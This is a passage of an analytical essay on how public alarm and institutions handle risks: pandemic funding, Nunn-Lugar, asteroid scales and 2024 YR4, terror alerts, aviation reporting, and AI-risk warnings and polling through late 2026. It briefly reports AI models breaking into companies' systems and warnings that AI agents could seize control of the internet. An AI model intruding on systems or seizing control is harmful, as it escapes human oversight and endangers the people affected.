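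Routine spending is a better measure of a government's continued attention to a threat than emergency spending, which naturally falls when an emergency ends. US federal grants that helped state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020. Similar grants for hospitals fell from about $515 million in 2004 to $275 million in 2020. Both cuts were larger after adjusting for inflation. Officials also distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from the national stockpile in 2009 and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

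COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans but did not end the cycle, which suggests that a catastrophe alone is not enough to end it. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on preparing for the next pandemic, and in March 2022 it asked for $88 billion over five years. Congress approved neither plan. In June 2023 it took back about $27 billion in unspent pandemic money, and that September it let parts of the main preparedness law lapse.

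Fading attention explains only some of this. A disaster can draw attention to a danger and still make it harder for people to agree about it. COVID-19 left Americans bitterly divided over vaccines and lockdowns. The health department canceled about $500 million in mRNA vaccine projects in August 2025 because its leaders distrusted the vaccines, not because they had forgotten the pandemic.

Governments and foundations have used short periods of alarm to create organizations that kept working after the alarm had passed, much as Downs predicted. In 2006, after the bird flu scare, Congress created an agency to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies, and the agency later helped pay for several COVID-19 vaccines. In 2017, after Ebola, governments and foundations set up an international vaccine fund, which was supporting work on COVID-19 vaccines by January 2020.

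### Nunn-Lugar and the Soviet arsenal

The United States did more about another danger as public interest in it fell. In August 1991 hard-line communists failed to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union began to break up with roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Weapons and nuclear material might now go missing, and several new countries might keep the missiles on their soil, but most Americans saw the end of the Cold War as good news.

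Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Les Aspin, his House counterpart, proposed up to $1 billion in aid to the Soviet Union. They withdrew the plan in November because many colleagues did not want to vote for foreign aid in a recession. Nunn then worked with Richard Lugar, a senior Republican on foreign policy, on a smaller version. They invited senators to a private briefing, where the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter explained what could happen to Soviet weapons. On November 25 the Senate approved the new plan by 86 votes to 8. It let the Pentagon use up to $400 million from its existing budget to help secure and destroy the weapons.

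Nunn and Lugar met all three conditions Meyer and his co-authors describe. Their colleagues trusted them on defense, the attempted coup had happened three months earlier, and they asked for something the Pentagon could do without new money. They also made it easier to vote yes by calling the plan defense instead of aid. In terms of Jones and Baumgartner's equation, they lowered the cost of a decision, *C*, when they had little hope of increasing the public signal, *S*.

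Over the next two decades the program helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory. Arms treaties and hard bargaining also contributed to these results, and nobody can count the thefts that better locks and guards prevented. The program's future was never secure. House Republicans cut parts of it in the mid-1990s, and Russia ended most of the cooperation by the end of 2014.

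### When a few officials are enough

The Nunn-Lugar Act shows that policy does not always need a worried public, though in this case it did need worried senators. Few voters were thinking about loose warheads, but heavy news coverage of the Soviet collapse made the danger politically salient.

It was also much easier for a small group to handle than pandemic preparedness. The Pentagon already had the money and the authority, and the sums were small by its standards. No American industry stood to lose, some companies gained contracts, and Russia wanted the help. Much of the work, such as cutting up missiles, was also permanent, so it did not depend on Congress's continued support. Pandemic preparedness does, because respirators expire and trained staff leave, and legislators have to keep paying for it through long periods when few people are asking them to.

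Two cases can't prove a rule, but together with the research on budgets and elections they suggest that governments are more likely to need public attention to take on large recurring costs, create new legal powers, or pass rules that a well-funded industry opposes, as with much AI legislation. A few committed officials may be enough when they can act within their existing powers and budgets, especially if they can complete the work.

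Working quietly has its own risks. A program that depends on two senators can lose them to retirement or an election, and officials who face little public scrutiny may spend years on the wrong danger. Publicity can also backfire. If Nunn and Lugar had campaigned loudly for their plan, they might have alerted more voters to poorly secured warheads, but they might also have drawn attention to the fact that Congress was sending money to Moscow in a recession.

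Public alarm usually lasts for months, but preparation takes years, so when governments commit to preparing may matter more than how alarmed people are. If politicians create an agency, secure several years of funding or agree on what will trigger a response while voters are still concerned, their successors will have less to decide after voters have moved on. Politicians who only hold hearings and provide emergency relief during that time won't get the same chance until another disaster.

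## Scales, triggers and standing bodies that keep a danger under watch

Some of what governments set up during an alarm is meant to outlast it. Asteroid monitoring is a good test of whether this can work, because hardly anyone worries about asteroids. Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, cite a survey in which people ranked an asteroid impact the second least likely of 100 possible dangers. Yet NASA's planetary defense budget grew by more than 4,000% in ten years, although the $138 million requested for 2023 was still only about half a percent of the agency's total.

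### The Torino scale

When astronomers discover an asteroid, they have only a few nights of observations and often can't rule out a collision years ahead. They debated whether to keep such cases secret and decided to publish them. In 1999 a working group of the International Astronomical Union, meeting in Turin, adopted a scale that Richard Binzel of MIT had devised to explain these cases to the public. It combines an object's size and its chance of hitting Earth into one number from 0 to 10.

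| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The chance of a collision is practically zero, or the object is too small to do damage |
| 1 | A routine discovery that gives the public no reason for concern |
| 2–4 | Astronomers should pay attention; level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction |
| 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global destruction |
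| 8–10 | A certain collision, with local, regional or global destruction |

Collisions at level 10 happen once in 100,000 years or less often, according to NASA's page on *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*. The scale's first version described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern", and critics complained that it frightened people. Binzel and other astronomers changed the wording to "meriting attention by astronomers" but did not change the calculation, according to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*.

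Only two or three asteroids a year reach level 1, and most soon drop back to 0. Before 2024, just two had risen above level 1, according to *2024 YR4* (2026). Apophis spent a week at level 4 in 2004, and another asteroid spent three months at level 2 in 2006.

Astronomers use a second measure, the Palermo scale, to decide which objects to look at first:

$$PS=\log_{10}\frac{p}{f\,T}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the object will hit Earth, *f* is the average number of impacts per year that are at least as powerful, and *T* is the number of years until the possible collision. A score of 0 means the object's risk equals the background risk, which is the risk from all other impacts at least as powerful over the same period. The European Space Agency's monthly *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) mentions a new asteroid at −3.5, or about 1/3,000 of the background risk.

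The agency's list of objects that might hit Earth had 2,221 entries that month, and politicians could safely ignore all of them. Asteroid monitoring meets Herbert Simon's test for a new office because it takes in far more information than it passes on.

### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. It was about 60 meters across, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten civilization. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructed the events for NASA from 36 interviews and about 900 emails.

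| Date | NASA's estimate of the chance of impact in December 2032 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late December | About 0.05% | The asteroid reaches level 1 |
| January 21 | 0.55% | NASA staff expect the odds to keep rising |
| January 27–30 | Just over 1% | The asteroid reaches level 3, and NASA and the United Nations notify governments |
| February 18 | 3.1% | The odds peak |
| February 19 | 1.5% | New observations halve the odds |
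| February 24 | 0.004% | Astronomers send a closing notice |

Asteroid 2024 YR4's peak chance of impact was the highest NASA had recorded for an object of its size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

The odds rose because astronomers were learning more about the asteroid's path. Suppose early observations show only that on the day in question the asteroid will be somewhere on a line 100 Earth-widths long, and that Earth is on it too. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths. If Earth is still on it, the chance is now 3%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. The next improvement will probably leave Earth off the line, and the chance will drop almost to zero.

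An asteroid's current odds of impact also indicate how often such odds should later reach a given level. Among 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact, about one should hit. Among those that later reach 20%, one in five should hit, so no more than about five of the original 100 can reach 20%. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, a navigation engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, used simulations to estimate a 70% chance that the odds for the asteroid 2024 YR4 would pass 1%. On February 4 he told astronomers that the odds could exceed 20% in the worst case but would probably fall below 0.1%, according to slides from IAWN (2025), the International Asteroid Warning Network.

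The monitoring also continued when wildfires in January forced the laboratory to evacuate and shut down its servers. Farnocchia kept working from his home in Idaho, and two centers in Italy calculated the odds independently. Karl Deutsch had recommended this kind of duplication, although the American side nearly depended on one man.

A radar measurement in the first days would probably have settled the question, according to the radar specialist Lance Benner. But the radar that could have made it, at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, collapsed in 2020, and the US government did not rebuild it. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 removed the last doubts. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that the asteroid can't hit Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

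### Did the episode cost astronomers any trust?

Nobody seems to have surveyed people about asteroid warnings both before and after the episode, so there is no good evidence on whether trust fell or held up. Borzych calls the public messaging a success because NASA and ESA were open and accurate and most of the press coverage was sober. But one newspaper redrew an amateur's map of possible impact sites to include several more countries, and smaller papers copied it. A scientist writing for Georgia Tech recalled that people got accurate numbers but did not always understand what they meant.

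Pew Research Center (2025) comes closest to measuring whether the asteroid warning damaged NASA's reputation. The share of Americans with a favorable view of NASA fell from 67% in July 2024 to 64% in August 2025, but the rating of the Postal Service, which had nothing to do with the asteroid, also fell three points over that period. NASA's larger drop, from 74% to 67%, came before the asteroid was discovered. These figures show no obvious damage, but people who like NASA may still ignore its next warning.

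Better evidence may come eventually. Melamed and colleagues found very high trust in scientists on asteroid risk in the United States and Britain in 2023, and someone could repeat their survey. *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk* (Wier and McAleavy, 2026) describes a planned study of how the public and emergency managers see the danger, but the interviews start only in spring 2027.

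Experiments with weather forecasts suggest that changing the odds does limited harm to trust. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) had students advise schools on whether to close for snow, using forecasts made two days and one day ahead. The analysis covered 363 students, who rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

| Forecast | Average trust |
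|---|---|
| The second forecast repeated the first | 3.21 |
| The second forecast revised the first | 3.07 |
| The second forecast proved right | 3.35 |
| The second forecast proved wrong | 2.93 |

Being wrong reduced trust three times as much as changing the forecast did. The comparison is slightly unfair because the errors were larger, at two inches of snow, than the revisions, which averaged an inch and a half. The students also saw only one revision at a time, while the odds for 2024 YR4 changed repeatedly over two months. Still, the result supports publishing each new estimate rather than holding back a change for the sake of consistency.

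### The terrorism color code

The US government introduced a public scale for terrorism in March 2002, with five levels from green to red. It never went below yellow, the middle level. Security Magazine counted 16 changes, most of them in the early years. In February 2009 the national level was yellow and the level for flights was orange, although the Department of Homeland Security's official alert page, *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), reported "no credible information warning of an imminent, specific threat". Both levels were still the same in December 2010, according to the department's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010).

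At each color of the code, federal agencies had to take set measures, such as closer surveillance or restricted access to buildings. But states, cities and the public got no specific instructions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System*. Some cities made up their own, such as canceling police leave at orange. The police chief of Portland, Maine, said he learned of changes from CNN and got official word eight hours later. Bruce Schneier, in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, contrasts the code with the military's DEFCON levels, which specify what each unit should do.

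A task force reviewed the code in 2009 and found that it had worked reasonably well for police and other emergency workers but poorly for the public, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). Its members also thought there was no system for lowering the level once it had been raised. Security Debrief quotes their conclusion that the public was indifferent to the code at best and lacked confidence in it at worst, though this was their judgment, not a survey result.

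Asteroids normally rate 0 on the Torino scale, so a 3 stands out. Under the color-coded terror alert system, Americans lived for nine years at a level that officially meant a "significant" risk of attack. That difference may help explain the code's failure. The rarity of its changes is a weaker explanation, because Torino ratings above 1 are even rarer.

The two scales also differ in how a level is lowered. An asteroid's level falls when its odds of impact fall, and anyone can check those odds against published observations. Lowering a terrorism level depended on secret intelligence and a cabinet secretary's decision. A secretary who lowered it shortly before an attack would have faced terrible blame, while one who left it at yellow risked very little.

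In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its color code with alerts that expire on a set date unless officials extend them. The expiry dates were supposed to keep warnings from staying in place indefinitely, but in December 2015 the department added a milder notice, the bulletin, and kept renewing it for years.

### Nuclear events and aviation reports

Unlike the Torino scale and the color code, which rate possible dangers, the International Nuclear Event Scale rates events that have already happened. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. National authorities rate events in their own country and are supposed to report anything at level 2 or above within a day or so. A minister who hears about a leak can quickly learn whether it was a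 1 or a 5, and can usually leave a 1 to the regulator.

The scale is less useful during a disaster. Japanese officials rated the Fukushima accident a 4 on March 12, 2011, and a 5 on March 18. They raised it to 7 only on April 12, although most of the radioactive material had escaped in March. They had little reliable data at first, but a government that rates its own accident also has a reason to start low. Fukushima's final rating was the same as Chernobyl's, although Chernobyl had released several times as much radioactive material, because the scale stops at 7. A rating also doesn't require anyone to act, since evacuations follow separate rules.

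American aviation collects warnings about much smaller events. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had almost made the same mistake, but that airline warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings to everyone.

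Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. This gives people a selfish reason to report even when no recent crash has frightened them. Experienced pilots and controllers read the reports, and their job is to treat a near miss as a warning when it might otherwise reassure people. They alert whoever can fix the problem, such as an airport with a confusing taxiway sign.

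The system has gathered more than two million reports, but its effect on safety is hard to isolate. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, partly because of better training and collision-warning equipment. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them.

### Triggers and fixed dates

A trigger is a measurable condition, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to act. It lets people debate what would be alarming before it happens. Some AI companies have adopted thresholds that work the same way. The asteroid 2024 YR4 met two triggers in the same week, with different results.

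IAWN must warn of any object larger than 10 meters with more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth, and this rule led to action when all three centers agreed on January 27 that the asteroid had passed 1%. NASA notified other US agencies the next evening, IAWN notified the United Nations on January 29, and the United Nations told its members on January 30. The Trump administration had taken office only the week before, and its new staff did not know the procedure. Nicola Fox, NASA's head of science, told Congress that this was the first time anyone had used it. The procedure also included a notice to end the warning, which the color code never had. IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025) on February 24.

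The second trigger did not lead to the planned response. An international group of space agencies is supposed to start planning a mission when an object larger than 50 meters has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. The asteroid 2024 YR4 appeared to meet all three conditions, but the threshold was only a guideline, so the group could wait. On February 5 it decided that specific recommendations were "premature" and that it would look again by early May, or sooner if the threat grew.

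The group turned out to be right, since the odds fell sharply within three weeks. But waiting until May was a risk, because a later analysis considered launching a spacecraft toward the asteroid in December 2025, and the wait would have used about three of the ten months available. The engineer who led the analysis thought such a fast mission was beyond current technology anyway, which is arguably a reason to start earlier.

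Effort explains much of the difference. A notification takes a few emails, so by the cost-loss rule it is worth sending even when the danger is unlikely. Planning a mission takes far more work, and astronomers expected much better information within weeks. People are tempted to override a threshold that ignores how soon they will know more. The group at least set a date for its next decision, so the delay could not become permanent unnoticed.

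Fixed reporting dates do not depend on anyone noticing a problem. IAWN's steering committee meets every February, and its 2025 meeting fell while the odds of an impact were rising. Astronomers used it to agree on how to share telescopes and report their errors. NASA's Kelly Fast said she would have called a meeting if none had been scheduled, so the date was convenient but not essential. ESA publishes its newsletter every month, whether or not anything is threatening Earth. The weakness of a fixed date is that an organization can meet it with an empty report.

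### When nobody reads the reports

A routine can go on long after people stop paying attention to it, and even specialists can miss an alert. When 2024 YR4 reached level 1, the alert appeared on a public NASA website. Astronomers who track orbits follow that site, but most who measure asteroids' size and composition do not. NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed the asteroid until January 2, but its astronomers didn't hear about it in time. The astronomer who reported the discovery also missed the alert.

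NASA and its partners responded by testing automatic messages. When another asteroid, 2025 FA22, reached level 1 in April 2025, a message prompted staff to look at it the same day, and it was back at 0 within days. But Borzych expects two new telescopes to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current ones do. If level 1 alerts grew in proportion, there would be 20 or 30 a year, and astronomers might start to skip them. Discoveries haven't risen yet, as ESA's newsletter shows fewer in 2026 than in 2025.

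Aviation had a far worse failure on January 29, 2025, the same evening that IAWN notified the United Nations. An Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Investigators then found in existing records that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

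Pilots had also been reporting close calls with helicopters there for years, but the FAA closed the helicopter route only after the crash. It had plenty of data but apparently no agreed number of close calls that would have forced it to act sooner. Such a limit might have saved those 67 people if someone had been responsible for checking the count.

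## Public warnings about AI since 2023

Public warnings about AI also lack an agreed limit that would force anyone to act, so each one has to attract attention on its own. Lichtenberg (2026) compares several of the best-known warnings in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Their audiences did not shrink steadily from one warning to the next, which is evidence against the idea that repetition steadily wears people out.

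| Date | Warning | Views on the social network X |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Elon Musk and others sign an open letter calling for a moratorium on more powerful AI systems | No count |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, leaves Google so that he can speak freely about the risks | No count |
| May 2023 | Leading scientists and company heads sign a one-sentence statement about extinction | No count |
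| May 2024 | Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and says safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma resigns from OpenAI's rival Anthropic and says "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development | No count |
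| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and says it and OpenAI are "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days |

The view counts are rough. Sharma's count covers only two days, and X adds a view whenever it shows someone a post, whether or not they read it. Lichtenberg at one point equates Coxon's views with "over 100 million accounts", although one person can view a post many times. But these problems can't explain a hundredfold gap. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* put Coxon's total at 142 million after about a day and a half, a shorter period than Sharma's count covers.

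Habituation could explain why Sharma's warning drew less attention than Leike's, but not why attention recovered with Coxon's. A new kind of signal can revive a habituated response, but Coxon's warning was, like the previous two, a resignation post by an AI researcher. He was also fairly junior and had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

The May 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" got a great deal of press coverage. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero until that month, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

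### Why Coxon's warning spread

Lichtenberg suggests that the public had changed more than the message. When Hinton and Leike resigned, hardly anyone was campaigning against data centers. By September 2026, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of that year. Coxon was therefore addressing many people who already resented the industry.

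The dates fit this explanation only loosely. Three separate trackers found that opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026. Sharma resigned as this was happening, but reached far fewer people than Leike had two years earlier. The employees' letter came in July, well after the turn, and its signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, but it caused nothing like the same uproar. Anger about data centers may have helped Coxon, but it wasn't enough by itself. Worrying about an electricity bill also gives people no particular reason to believe that AI could cause extinction.

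Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, in which a danger seems more plausible because other people keep mentioning it. He points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma. Cascades can also start largely by chance, for example when a few popular accounts share a post early.

A simple model shows how much difference a small push can make. Suppose each person who shares a post leads, on average, *R* others to share it, and *R* is below 1. The total number of shares that one person starts, counting their own, is

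$$1+R+R^2+R^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

If *R* is 0.9, the total is 10 shares, and if *R* is 0.99, it is 100. If people are 10% more likely to share a post, it can therefore be shared ten times as often. On this model, the two explanations work together, because resentment of the industry could raise *R* slightly and luck could account for the rest of a post's spread.

Coxon also had support that the earlier warners lacked. Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Two more Anthropic researchers followed, and one of them called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." All three still worked there, which made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. In July, AI models had also broken into other companies' systems, which gave politicians a recent example to think of. One viral post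 is too little evidence to tell how much each factor mattered.

### September 2026

Coxon posted his warning on September 8. The next day Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton told the BBC Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

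Members of Congress reacted within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused AI companies of being in a "blind race to build a death machine first." Representative Ted Lieu, also a Democrat, renewed his call for a way to shut AI systems down in an emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who had already proposed banning superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses competition with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed.

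Lichtenberg and Axios both describe this response as bipartisan, but Cruz is the only Republican member of Congress either quotes on the danger. Most of what they report, such as statements and briefings, is also easy for a senator to do. Passing a law is harder because it needs votes from people who may lose something if it passes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than most politicians on September 12, when he said that the industry should slow down. He warned that without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could seize control of the internet within a year, possibly six months, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay, as did Musk, according to SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

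When a reporter asked President Trump on September 11 whether he had concerns about extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any," according to SmarterArticles. He said he was worried about failing to win at AI, and he later called the fears a hoax. On September 29 he met AI executives, including Amodei, at the White House.

### Did opinion change?

An availability cascade should change what people believe as well as what they post, but the polls show little sign of a change in belief. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. The figure was 64% in a survey that AP-NORC dates to September and that Ortutay and Sanders of the Associated Press reported in October; 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The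 pollsters worded the question differently, so the changes between these polls mean little, but a large jump in September would probably have been visible.

SmarterArticles says that belief in the danger did rise in September. It bases this on a Public First poll of 2,064 adults, conducted for *Politico* on September 13–15, and on an earlier YouGov survey. The Argument's summer poll of voters provides a third comparison.

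| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |

The polls asked different questions, so the rise from 53% to 63% is weak evidence that concern grew. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% might call it a moderate risk but would not call it likely. The 63% in the *Politico* poll combines the 26% who chose "moderate" with the 37% who thought the risk was significant or almost certain. The middle row also suggests that the polls are not comparable, because it is hard to believe that fear fell by half in the spring of 2026 and then more than doubled. To find out whether the September warnings changed anyone's mind, a pollster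 would need to have asked the same question before and after them.

People's views on policy depend just as much on the question. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September found that 91% considered guardrails on AI important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But when *Politico* asked about a pause, 48% were in favor and 31% wanted development to continue. "Guardrails" can mean almost anything, so they are easy to support. Even the 48% who favored a pause may not have thought much about its downsides.

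*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said it about competing with China, which is the president's main reason for not slowing AI development. Two-thirds disapproved of how he was handling AI.

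It is unclear how fast attention faded after September. Opinion polls can't measure this, because people may stay worried about something they have stopped reading about. Weekly counts of news stories from October to December, like the ones Hayes made after mass shootings, would show whether coverage lasted weeks or months. Search counts would also help if they separated people looking for news about extinction from people looking for a chatbot. Magazines were still publishing long articles about Coxon in early October, but a few articles are weak evidence of how much coverage there was overall.

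### AI in the 2026 midterms

The congressional elections on November 3 came eight weeks after Coxon's post. In an AP-NORC survey on October 8–12, 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). By comparison, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran.

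The 35% is consistent with the 6% of voters who had put AI in their top two issues that summer, because people in the October survey could name as many issues as they liked. The survey's five figures add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three. A voter could count AI as important and still rank it fifth. That would also explain why the share naming AI in answer to Gallup's open question, which mostly picks up people's first thoughts, stayed at about 1% in September.

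Questions about Congress's agenda gave similar results. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living and seven in ten for ending the war. About the same share gave high priority to investigating the Trump administration as to AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and Iran led Gallup's list. In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters called data-center construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for Iran.

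Even people who cared a lot about AI had no obvious way to vote on it. An issue usually decides votes when the parties take different positions, and on AI they mostly hadn't. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In a YouGov survey around the start of June, similar shares of Democrats (71%) and Republicans (66%) said AI was advancing too quickly.

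Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favored safety rules did well, and those results may matter more to politicians than polls do. According to the article, strong AI legislation is now much more likely as a result, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

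### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction is the wrong danger for campaigners to talk about if they want more people to act on AI. They give three psychological reasons: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and have trouble relating to a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

To test this, they wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people picked as most and least compelling equally often would score about zero.

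Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

The ranking is fairly convincing, but it shows less than Trippenbach and colleagues claim. They write in their abstract that existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in their results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could have a lot of influence. One about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and a better-written message about extinction might have raised the result for existential risk. This kind of test also measures only relative appeal, so one theme has to come last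 even if people find all 18 messages persuasive.

The researchers wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, but the experiment only measured which messages participants chose on a screen. Their focus groups suggest that the messages people choose may not be the ones that make them act. People in the focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw AI's effect on those jobs as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

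Coxon's post, the most widely viewed warning, was about everyone dying. That fits poorly with the theory that people push away reminders of death, but it doesn't refute the theory, because people can view a post without acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues also consider the 1983 film *The Day After* to have mobilized people successfully, which they explain by noting that many viewers could remember the Second World War. But the studies that Fiske reviewed found little lasting effect.

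### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings of extinction attract too much attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." On this view, the time legislators spend on a hypothetical superintelligence leaves them less time for biased hiring software or fake pornography.

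In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim through three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Each participant read five headlines on one topic (extinction, immediate harms or benefits), except for a control group, which read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. All participants then rated AI's risks.

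The table shows how far the headlines about extinction moved the average rating, compared with the control group.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
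| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the experiments. If none were true, about three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researchers used a stricter one. The −0.42 narrowly failed it, and there was no such drop in the third experiment, the largest. Most of the increases in the second and third rows are uncertain for the same reason, though the +0.18 is not. People in all the groups also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

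This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people much less worried about other harms. It agrees with the research on COVID-19 and climate change, in which a new worry did not replace an old one. But attention did shift in that research, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure attention. They asked every participant about immediate harms, so nobody had to think of them unprompted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their result also leaves open whether talk of extinction changes what institutions fund, study and regulate.

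There is less evidence about institutions, but it doesn't support the critics either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms, since attention to those harms held steady or grew while such talk increased. However, attention to immediate harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction.

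News coverage doesn't seem to have been full of doomsday warnings either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in 31,252 articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common kind. In the United States, outlets on the right gave the most space to criminals and other people misusing AI. The researchers could retrieve only about a sixth of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. Their data also end almost two years before Coxon's post in September 2026, by which time the balance could have been quite different.

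### Warnings as advertising

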